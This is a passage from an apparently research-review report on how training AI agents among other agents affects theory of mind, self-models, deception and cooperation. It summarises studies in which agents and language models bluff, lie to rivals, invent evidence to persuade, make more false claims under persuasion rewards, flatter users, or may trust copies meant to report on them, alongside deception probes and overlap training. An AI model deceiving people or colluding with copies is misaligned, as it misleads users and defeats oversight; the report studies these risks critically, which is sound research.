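The evidence that ToMnet represents beliefs is mostly behavioural, because the test measures its predictions. The training data also included swaps that agents hadn't seen, so ToMnet could have learned that agents return to the last place where an object was in view. In a replication published in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), the network predicted movements accurately, but it seemed to do so mainly by recognising patterns in its training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios.

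Whichever explanation is right, ToMnet achieved its results by being trained to predict behaviour. This weakens the claim that AI systems need social training to learn about other minds. It also means that developers can't prevent a system from learning how others think just by training it without other agents, if its training data includes plenty of behaviour to predict.

### Language models and their users

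Language models have practised predicting an enormous amount of written human behaviour. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) reviews tests of whether they can follow false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and social blunders. Models sometimes did better than people, but their scores could change a great deal with the wording of the question. Van Duijn and colleagues, cited by Ward, found that models did better after training to follow instructions. They suggested that such training rewards cooperative communication, which has to take account of the other person. If so, ordinary chatbot training may already teach models some of what supporters of social training hope it would teach.

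A test of whether training on games against other agents improves a model's theory of mind would need to use unfamiliar stories or conversations, because a model could get better at the games without learning anything about what people believe. It might only learn how a typical opponent bids in poker, for example. The test would also need to compare the model with a copy that had practised equally hard puzzles without other agents, since any improvement might otherwise just reflect better reasoning in general.

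Such an improvement would make a model more useful and more dangerous. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a tax return. The user might want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work, and a model that can tell which of these the user wants will give better help. It can also leave out what the user already knows and explain the rest at the right level.

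But the same skill can harm the user. Street points to evidence that models give less accurate answers to people who seem less able to judge those answers. She also warns that a model that predicts how its answers will make people feel may learn to please them, even when this goes against what they want in the long run. Wrong inferences are dangerous too, especially when a model can act on them by itself. In one of Street's examples, a user complains about his boss, and the model mistakes this for a wish to send the boss a resignation email.

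A model needs to understand people to serve them, so developers can't make it safe by removing that understanding. They have to control what the model uses it for, which the reward strongly influences.

### Why an agent might model itself

There is very little evidence that training among other agents by itself gives an agent a self-model. The idea is plausible because an agent that bargains with others has to predict how they will respond to it, and representing what they have seen it do and what they expect it to do next may help. But in the experiments closest to the question, researchers either built the self-model into the agent or studied language models that had already learned about themselves in other ways.

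An agent can also benefit from a self-model when it is alone, and a complicated body may be reason enough to have one. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared robots that planned their movements using a model of their own bodies with robots that learned each task directly. The more independent ways a robot could move, the more it gained from a self-model, with a very strong correlation (R² = 0.90).

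Ward distinguishes four abilities in language models that are often all called self-awareness. A model may know facts about systems like itself, know that those facts apply to it, learn about its own internal states without relying on its training data, or examine its goals and change them. A story by the philosopher John Perry illustrates the difference between the first two. A shopper follows a trail of sugar round a shop, looking for the person with the torn bag, until he realises that the bag is his own. Similarly, a model might know that developers retrain systems that misbehave without realising that it is one of those systems. It could not feign obedience to avoid retraining until it realised this.

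Ward found some evidence for the first three abilities in the models of the time and knew of no tests for the fourth. He describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky decisions. The models could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks, although the examples never mentioned this inclination. The training used fixed examples and involved no other agents.

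### Networks that predict themselves

If social training did produce self-models, they might make agents easier to understand. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave networks a second job alongside an ordinary one such as recognising handwritten digits. Each network also had to predict the activity of some of its own neurons. The training algorithm minimised

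L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · Σ(âᵢ − aᵢ)²,

where L_c is the error on the ordinary task, aᵢ is the actual activity of neuron i, âᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and n is the number of neurons it has to predict. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of the two jobs.

A network can reduce the second term by making better predictions or by changing its own activity so that there is less to predict. The researchers expected networks to do some of both, and so to become simpler. On two image tasks and one text task, networks that predicted their own activity were simpler on both of the researchers' measures of complexity. Accuracy on the ordinary task usually stayed about the same, though the smallest networks failed to learn it when self-prediction was weighted too heavily.

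No other agents took part in these experiments. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a simpler network should be easier for others to predict, and so a better partner, but they didn't test this. Developers can also simplify networks with ordinary penalties on large weights, so simplicity alone isn't a sign that a network models itself.

Attention in a neural network is a set of numbers that determine how much each part of the input influences the result. An attention schema is a part of the network that learns to predict the network's own attention. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) reported preliminary signs that such schemas help agents coordinate. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) later tested the schemas' effect on others in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*.

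In Farrell and colleagues' first experiment, a sender network classified pictures while the researchers recorded its attention. A receiver network then had to learn to tell real recordings from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the receiver was right.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
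| **Sender without schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the receiver a schema added about 6 percentage points on average, while giving the sender one added about 22. Modelling itself therefore helped an agent mainly by making it easier for others to read, and less by helping it read others.

The size of that benefit is open to doubt. The schema networks also had a component that set some of their attention to zero, and the recordings included these zeros. A recording with many zeros may be easier to tell from a scrambled one for that reason alone. The researchers showed that the schema gave no general advantage in learning new picture tasks, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the zeros made the recordings easier to tell apart.

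They then had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. Both networks received more reward for each newly coloured pixel and less when they chose the same pixels in the same turn, so each had to predict which pixels the other would choose. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels as training went on, while its partner remained cautious. This makes sense if the network with the schema had become more predictable than its partner.

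These agents did train together, but the researchers had installed the schemas, so the experiment shows that adding a self-model can improve cooperation, not that training together would produce one. Agents that model themselves might also be easier for people to monitor, which would help with alignment, but people can't necessarily read a network just because another network can. The reward probably also affects how readable agents become. In the colouring task, both agents gained when each could predict the other, whereas a poker player loses by being predictable, so competitive training might make agents harder to read.

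### Models that think they are playing themselves

Language models already have some idea of who they are, if only because developers tell them their names. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, examined whether this affects how they treat a partner. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player who contributed C points when the total was T ended the round with

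(10 − C) + 0.8 · T.

For each point a player contributes, both players receive 0.8 points. Each player ends with 10 points if both keep everything and 16 if both contribute everything. A selfish player should therefore contribute nothing, unless it thinks its partner will make exactly the same choice.

The researchers told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or that it was playing itself, identified by name. The second statement was false, since GPT-4o was actually playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. They also told some models to pursue the common good or their own payoff.

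In the first study, when both players were models with selfish instructions, they contributed about 2 to 3 more points per round if the other player was identified by their own name. (One sentence in the paper reports a decrease, but the results table and a later passage both show an increase.) This fits the idea that a selfish player should cooperate with an exact copy. But that idea doesn't explain why models that were both instructed to pursue the common good contributed less against their own name, by as much as 2.8 points for Qwen3.

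The effect shrank sharply when the researchers repeated the study with reworded instructions, without asking the models to explain their choices or reminding them of the rules and their opponent before every round. Only two of the 36 average differences exceeded one point, and with selfish instructions Llama and Qwen now gave slightly less to their supposed copies. The reminders may have contributed to the larger effect in the first study. In one game of that study, Sonnet 4 wrote that it had been reminded for the seventh time that it was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and that this suggested the game was competitive.

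This behavioural evidence for a self-model is fairly weak. A model might respond to the name "GPT-4o" because of what it has read about GPT-4o, without treating it as itself. Researchers could test this by telling a model that it faces some other named model. The models also hadn't trained on the game together, so the study doesn't show what social training would do.

In subagent training, a model often works with copies of itself, and the first study suggests that just labelling a partner as a copy can change how a model behaves towards it. Developers should therefore check whether their models tend to trust copies. That tendency would help copies work as a team, but it would be a serious problem if one copy had the job of reporting another's misconduct.

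### Making "you" look like "me"

Some researchers want to reduce deception by making a model's representations of itself and of others more similar. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) describe training language models to increase this similarity, which they call self-other overlap. They were inspired by studies of empathy, in which a person's brain responds to someone else's pain partly as it does to their own.

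They began with pairs of almost identical prompts. One prompt tells the model that it plans to steal an object and asks which room it would recommend to itself. The other says that Bob plans to steal the object and asks which room the model would recommend to Bob. The researchers ran both prompts through the model and recorded the activity at one chosen layer, A_self for the first and A_other for the second. They then adjusted the model to reduce

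L = (1/n) · Σ(A_self,i − A_other,i)²,

which is the average squared difference between the two patterns over the n recorded values. The training didn't reward honest answers or show the model any examples of them.

In the main test, the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal a valuable object. Only the model knows which room holds it and which holds a cheap object. Bob asks where the valuable object is, and sending him to the other room counts as deception. The researchers used objects and rooms that had not appeared in training. They also tried simply asking the models to be honest. In addition, they tested the trained models on a different story, a treasure hunt in which all three models had deceived Bob almost every time before training.

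| Model | Deceptive before | When asked to be honest | After overlap training | Treasure hunt after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

These are large reductions for a small amount of training, and in the two larger models they carried over completely to the treasure hunt. Mistral, the smallest, deceived there as much as it had before the training. Scores on a general test of conversation stayed the same for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the others.

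Of the studies of trained language models in this section, this one comes closest to causal evidence, because the researchers changed internal representations and the behaviour changed with them. But the training altered the models' weights, which may have had other effects. In Gemma, the researchers' first measure of overlap didn't change, although a different measure, taken over the attention layers, did. A useful control would be to bring the representations of unrelated pairs of prompts closer together by the same amount and see whether deception also fell.

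It is also unclear whether the models became honest in any deeper sense. A thief choosing a room for itself would choose the one with the valuable object. If the model processes Bob's question as though it were its own, it will name that room to Bob, whether or not it has any regard for the truth. The answer happens to be honest in this story, but with a partner who knows less or wants something different, the same habit could make a model less helpful, just as a chess coach who sincerely gave every beginner the advice he would want for himself would hardly help them.

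The main objection is that a useful agent must be able to tell itself from others. Carauleanu and colleagues accept this and tested whether their models still could after training. They told each model that it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought the object was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. So the models could still report a difference in belief when asked directly. Helping someone over a long conversation is harder, because the model has to keep track of such differences without being asked.

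The researchers also tried the method on two small agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the real goal. A red agent didn't know and tended to follow blue. Blue earned extra reward for luring red to the false landmark, and learned to do it. The researchers then trained blue further under the same reward, while also training its internal activity when red was nearby to be more similar to its activity when red was out of sight. They added a second term to keep blue's movements close to its earlier ones, so that it wouldn't lose its other skills. Blue came to behave like an agent that had never been rewarded for deception.

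This is the most relevant result for social training, because it suggests that developers can counteract a reward for deceit without removing the reward. Overlap, measured over enough episodes, also distinguished the original deceptive agent from the honest one every time. But an agent whose internal state barely changes when red appears may be honest only because it ignores red. That is enough when honesty means walking straight to the goal. If blue had to wait for red or steer it away from the trap, it would need the distinction that the training weakens.

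## When agents trained together learn to deceive

Self-play can teach an agent to bluff even when every part of the training works as intended. A very small poker game shows why. The pot holds 1 point. The bettor has the winning hand half the time, and only the bettor knows when. It can check, which means it bets nothing and the better hand takes the pot, or it can bet 1 point. If it bets, the opponent either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet, and the better hand takes everything.

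Suppose the bettor starts out honest, betting only with winning hands. The opponent learns to fold to every bet, because it loses a point whenever it calls. The bettor would now earn 1 point by betting with a losing hand and nothing by checking, so training reinforces the first bluff it happens to try. If bluffs become too common, the opponent learns to call and bluffing starts to lose points.

These pressures balance at the Nash equilibrium. Write q for the share of bets that are bluffs and c for the chance that the opponent calls. A call wins 2 points against a bluff and loses 1 against a winning hand, so the opponent does equally well by calling and folding when

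2q − (1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 1/3.

A bluff wins 1 point if the opponent folds and loses 1 if it calls, so the bettor does equally well by bluffing and checking when

(1 − c) − c = 0, which gives c = 1/2.

The bettor has to bet with half of its losing hands for a third of its bets to be bluffs. Its winning hands then earn 1.5 points on average and its losing hands earn 0, so it averages 0.75 a round. Against an opponent that responds well, a bettor that always bluffs or never bluffs earns only 0.5. Deception is part of the best way to play this game, so better training won't remove it.

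Reducing the bet from 1 point to 0.1 lowers the share of bets that are bluffs at equilibrium to one in twelve. But fining the bettor for bluffing can fail to reduce that share. Suppose the designers subtract half a point from the bettor's reward for each bluff. Bluffing then breaks even when the opponent calls a quarter of the time instead of half, so at equilibrium the opponent is more trusting and calls less often. A third of bets are still bluffs, because the fine doesn't change the opponent's payoffs. The fine stops the bluffing only if it exceeds 1 point, the most that a bluff can win. If the opponent never adapted and kept calling half the time, even a tiny fine would be enough.

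### Permitted, requested and unasked deception

Nobody would call a poker program misaligned for bluffing, because the rules permit it and the other players know that. In other cases, somebody requests the deception, for example by prompting a model to hide its role. Deception is unrequested if nobody told the agent to deceive and it could have done its job honestly, as when Claude lied to rival businesses in Vending Bench Arena.

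Permitted and requested deception mostly show what a system can do. Deception that nobody asked for is the best evidence of misalignment, because it shows what the system does when its developers and users wanted something else. The categories can overlap, since a game may permit every player to lie even if only some need to.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) also distinguishes lying from deception. It defines a lie as an intentionally false statement, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead for advantage. Steering a conversation towards a true but irrelevant fact can therefore be deceptive.

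### Hagglers and diplomats

An early example of learned deception comes from bargaining. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built programs that divided a few books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points for the whole collection, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One program then practised by reinforcement learning against a copy of the imitator, which was kept fixed because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. The program also planned by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the best average result.

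Against the original imitator, the program with both additions averaged 8.3 points to its opponent's 4.2. The researchers found many cases in which it showed interest in items that were worthless to it and later gave them up as a "compromise". In one negotiation, only the two hats had any value for the program. It first demanded everything except the ball. When the human partner refused, it offered to take just the hats and scored a perfect 10.

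Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The case falls between permitted and unasked deception, because hagglers often feign interest but the people in the training data were generally honest. The researchers don't report how many times the agents deceived, or separate the effect of training from the effect of planning. They note that deceit requires guessing what the other side believes, but they didn't test whether the agents did this. An agent that had only learned to open with a large demand would have produced the same conversation.

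The tactics worked less well on people. The program with both additions reached a deal with humans only 57.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the plain imitator. People often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and negotiating with the simulated partner had not prepared the program for that.

Five years later, Meta tried to build an honest player for Diplomacy, a game famous for betrayal. Seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies all at once. Alliances help for a while, but each player wants to win alone. Meta's system, Cicero, had a planner that predicted what everyone would do and chose moves, and a language model that wrote messages to match the plan. According to Meta, the language model had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and learned from more than 40,000 human games. *Human-level play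 in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero scored more than double the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league.

Meta described Cicero as largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, began as a challenge to that description. Their main example is a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. Cicero then promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that England had been fooled.

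Meta replied that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy. A better defence is that Cicero was designed to base its messages on the moves it was planning at the time, so it could make a promise sincerely and break it after the plan changed. That may explain many broken promises, but it doesn't explain the North Sea episode very well, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England. Either the language model had departed from the plan, or the design allowed misleading messages that fitted the plan.

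Cicero is weak evidence that training among other agents leads to deception. Reinforcement learning improved its planner, but involved no dialogue and did not directly control its messages. Its language model learned to write by imitating people playing a game in which betrayal is common. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an independent assessment, compared what players promised with what they had intended and what they did. It found that Cicero won through strategy and was rather limited at both deception and persuasion. Cicero does show that an agent can break its word even when each message matches its plan at the time.

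### Games that assign someone to lie

Many recent experiments use games in which a few players have a secret role. In Among Us, crewmates do chores around a spaceship while impostors try to kill them without being caught. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to throw out. The rules allow impostors to deceive the others, and they can hardly win without doing so.

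Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play 2,054 games in text, each with five crewmates and two impostors. The prompts explained the rules and each player's role but gave no examples of deceit. The researchers rated the models with the Elo system from chess, separately as impostors and as crewmates. An impostor rated Rᵢ that faces crewmates with an average rating of R_c has an expected chance of winning of

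E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − Rᵢ)/400)).

After a game, a player's rating changes by 32 · (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the player's predicted chance of winning. An impostor rated 1,700 is expected to beat crewmates rated 1,500 about 76% of the time, so it gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the rest. As crewmates, they were about as good as smaller and simpler models. The researchers conclude that as the most advanced models progress, they improve more at deceiving than at detecting deception.

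The design may exaggerate that difference. One of two impostors has more influence on the result than one of five crewmates, so a model's skill should show up more clearly in its impostor rating. That rating also reflects anything else that helps an impostor win, including well-timed killings.

None of the models had trained on the game, so a model apparently doesn't need practice in games of deceit to become good at them. The reasoning models had gone through reinforcement learning on other tasks, but the models also differed in size and age, so it's hard to say how much that training contributed. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out that the game measures the ability to deceive, not the willingness to deceive when a role doesn't require it. Crewmates, who had little reason to lie, almost never did.

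The researchers also tested whether a probe could detect deception from a model's internal activity. They trained the probe on examples in which a model was told to answer honestly or dishonestly, then applied it to the game. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying. This is encouraging for oversight, but the probe may partly have detected that the prompt called the player an impostor. Certain internal features also tracked dishonesty well, but adjusting them did not make the model lie less.

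*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analysed 1,100 games with impostors and found that models mostly gave vague or evasive answers instead of telling outright lies, and that deception rarely improved their chances of winning. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that an earlier study of a similar game, Hoodwinked, found that stronger models deceived better mainly because they argued more persuasively.

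Win rates alone can't settle this disagreement, because an impostor can win without changing anybody's mind. Mirakhor (2026) therefore built a version of Among Us in which players report what they believe at fixed points in each meeting, and used these reports to measure deception by its effect on the other players' beliefs over more than 8,700 games with 21 families of models.

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) simulates a game in which the prompts tell three of the ten players to deceive the other seven, so the deception is requested. Again, no model was trained on the game. When GPT-4o played every role, 93% of the traitors survived, compared with 33% when DeepSeek-V3 did. Curvo suggests that models' skill at deceiving may grow faster than their skill at detecting deception.

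The figures don't separate skill at deceiving from skill at detecting deception, because all ten players in a game were copies of the same model. Only 10% of the votes that GPT-4o cast as a loyal player were for traitors, compared with the 37.5% expected from random voting in the first round. So GPT-4o's traitors may have survived because its loyal players were bad at identifying them. Each model also played only ten games.

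In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied deception in the game Avalon, where a hidden minority of evil players can sabotage missions or help them succeed in order to look trustworthy. When Ellawela had GPT-5.1 think for longer, evil players more often cooperated on early missions before sabotaging later ones. This happened in 9 of 12 five-player games, compared with 27 of 76 with little thinking. The sample is small, but this is the strategy Ngo feared from the obedient chief executive in his example.

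The agents in Avalon also kept notes between games, and players with good reputations got 46% more places on missions. The game assigned roles at random each time, so a good reputation was no evidence of a player's current loyalty. Some agents noticed this and warned the others against relying on past games. Nobody updated the models, so the agents adapted through their notes alone, which makes this a group effect rather than a training effect.

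### Crewmates who made up evidence

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) trained models on a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor, starting with a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters. Rewarding the model only for winning did little to improve its conversation, because a crewmate could say something useful and still lose.

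The researchers therefore trained the crewmates to name the impostor from what they had seen and heard, and added a reward for speaking. Before and after each message, the program asked every living crewmate how likely it was to vote for the real impostor. If B is the sum of those probabilities, a crewmate earned

r = B_after − B_before

for its message. Suppose three crewmates start at 20%, 30% and 40%, and a message moves them to 50%, 50% and 60%. The sum rises from 0.9 to 1.6, so the speaker earns 0.7. The impostor received the opposite reward, which paid it for misleading the crew.

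The crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers then ran several rounds of self-play, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. Impostors learned to copy how crewmates talked and to accuse others, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them.

That deception was permitted, and the impostor's reward explicitly encouraged it. The crewmates' behaviour is more worrying. They sometimes invented evidence against the impostor and said whatever was most likely to persuade the others, although nobody had asked them to and they could have reported only what they had seen. But r depends on whether listeners end up with the right suspect, not on whether the message was true, so an invented sighting of the real impostor earned as much as an honest one if it was equally convincing.

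Sarkar and colleagues caution that small models often get facts wrong and that the untrained model also made things up. Training may have selected the most persuasive of these mistakes without producing anything like an intention to lie. The paper gives examples of false statements but doesn't report how often crewmates made them before and after training. Even so, this is one of the clearest examples of how rewarding agents for reaching the truth together can fail to reward them for telling it. An obvious next experiment would be to reward crewmates only for messages that match their own observations, and the program has the records needed to check this.

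In one version of the training, all the crewmates learned together and sometimes stopped speaking in meetings, so that only the impostor talked and everybody voted it out. The crewmates won nearly every game at first, but an impostor that knew about this habit could have defeated it by keeping quiet too. The researchers prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate fixed while the others learned.

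Agents may also mislead one another about what is worth learning. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews methods that let agents reward one another to encourage cooperation, and warns that a rival could use these rewards to manipulate other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, suppose one player always defects but gives its partner 2.5 points each time the partner cooperates. The partner now earns 2.5 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. If training and the rewards then stop, the partner keeps cooperating and earns nothing, while the first player collects 5 points a round. Chelărescu notes that most research on such rewards assumes that the agents are nearly identical, which hides the danger.

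### Winning over customers, voters and followers

The experiments in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) are closer to commercial uses of AI. The title refers to competition that leaves everybody worse off. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Their instructions were to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source, so any false claims went against those instructions.

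For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each chose the one they preferred. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most of them chose. In the second method, it also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages. The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task.

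The table shows the results of the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate rose above 50%. For sales, a pitch counts as a false claim if another model, GPT-4o, judged that it misrepresented the product. For speeches and posts, a message counts if it includes numbers that weren't in the source.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins (percentage points) | False claims before | False claims after |
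|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing killed 80 people, when the news story gave the toll as at least 78. The speeches also contained more populist language, and more posts encouraged unsafe behaviour.

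The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than this. It reports that a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, but that increase is from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Its figures for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. For example, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. For Qwen's sales pitches, the change in the table amounts to about 4 more misleading pitches out of 1,024.

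Two cases also fit badly with the idea that models win by lying. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no extra customers, and Llama's posts became more accurate and won more approval. El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misleading sales pitches and populist speeches increased again, but false numbers in speeches did not increase on average.

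Training did improve persuasion, at least for sales. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), a gain close to the one with simulated customers. That result doesn't show that false claims persuaded them.

This is social training only in a fairly weak sense. The reward depended on a rival message and an audience, but the rival was the same model and the audience never learned anything. Chatbot developers often train models similarly, by having a judge choose between two answers. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model on messages picked at random, which would have shown whether the extra training alone made the models less accurate. The models learned to please judges who weren't checking the facts, so the study supports the view that the reward matters more than the presence of other agents.

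The simulated audience saw the competing messages but not the source material behind them, so it could rarely catch a false claim, and the model risked little by making one. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize made-up claims because they know things from outside the conversation. Researchers could test this by giving some audience members the original product description and letting them reject any pitch that contradicted it. If false claims then fell while the model competed just as hard for customers, the problem would be the missing check rather than the competition.

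## When agents trained together cooperate, and with whom

Agents can fail to cooperate without deceiving each other. In a social dilemma, this happens when each agent takes as much as it can for itself. It often happened in early experiments with independent learners, which maximise their own reward and treat other agents as part of the environment.

### Apples and wolves

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move, but in most real situations it takes many steps and some skill. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two simple video games in which agents had to learn whether to cooperate or defect and how to do either. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game in which whole policies, rather than single moves, have the payoffs of a social dilemma.

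In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while after two hits. Hitting a rival earns no points, but removing it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and much less if apples were plentiful.

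In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches the prey, each wolf close enough gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves hunted together more often as the researchers raised the bonus for a joint catch or widened the area that counted as close.

So independent learners don't always defect, and how often they do depends a good deal on their surroundings and on which behaviour is harder to learn. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while meeting up for a hunt is harder than hunting alone. In both games, the larger network was better at learning the harder behaviour. This is a reason to doubt any general rule that more capable agents will cooperate more, or that they will cooperate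 less.

### Language models that demand every coin

Language models are trained on a lot of text about fairness, so they might keep cooperating in games where a network trained from scratch would not. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tested this with open models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each model played against itself, and the training rewarded each player for its own score. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the researchers renamed the two moves A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. All the models started out earning more than pure defectors would, then drifted towards defection.

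The most informative of their three games is Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their demands.

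Two players divide ten coins, each worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. If they tell each other their hands and the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, that player earns 100 and the other earns 0. Since the hands even out over time, both average 50 a round. If both always demand all ten coins, each gets five, so one earns 50 and the other 5, for an average of 27.5. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up averaging 27.5.

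The agents told each other their hands honestly and then demanded every coin. But when the researchers trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, the Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. The larger model, which the researchers had set to think only briefly, accepted this. The agents probably differed because an agent gains nothing by lying to a partner that will demand all the coins anyway, but gains a lot by lying to one that trusts it.

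These are small two-player games, and the training rewarded selfishness fairly directly. Still, the result is evidence that cooperative behavior learned from human text may not survive such a reward on its own.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Selfish players can have a good reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, a player earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A point in the next round is worth d points now, where d is the discount factor. d can also represent the chance that there will be a next round.

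Now suppose the partner uses permanent retaliation, which means it cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates with this partner earns 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A player who defects earns 5 at once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so

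d ≥ 0.5.

At d = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At d = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

Learners may not find cooperation even where the calculation shows it can last. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing alone, however large d is, so constant defection is also an equilibrium. Agents that start by moving at random rarely face steady retaliation, so defecting gets them more reward from the beginning. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners with a discount factor of 0.96. In their version of the game, each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and the learners averaged −1.98.

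In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more readily. In Gathering, this was probably because removing a rival takes time and brings rewards only afterwards.

### Rewards with envy and guilt

The most direct remedy is to change what the agents are rewarded for. Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent for the total score of both players, which is the case w = 1 in the earlier formula. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 49.9 with one another, almost the maximum. When they played against agents trained on their own scores, they got 17.5 and their opponents got 50.6. An agent rewarded equally for both players' points has no reason to stop cooperating with a partner that takes them all.

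Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a subtler reward from behavioural economics. With N players who earn r₁ to r_N, player i receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The first sum subtracts something when others do better, which is a crude model of envy. The second subtracts something when the player itself does better, which is a crude model of guilt. The numbers α and β set the strength of each.

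In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator now gets 5 − 5β instead of 5. Cooperating gets 3, so cooperating is better if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating gets −5α and defecting gets 1, so defecting is always better. Enough guilt therefore makes a player return cooperation, but neither feeling makes it cooperate with a defector.

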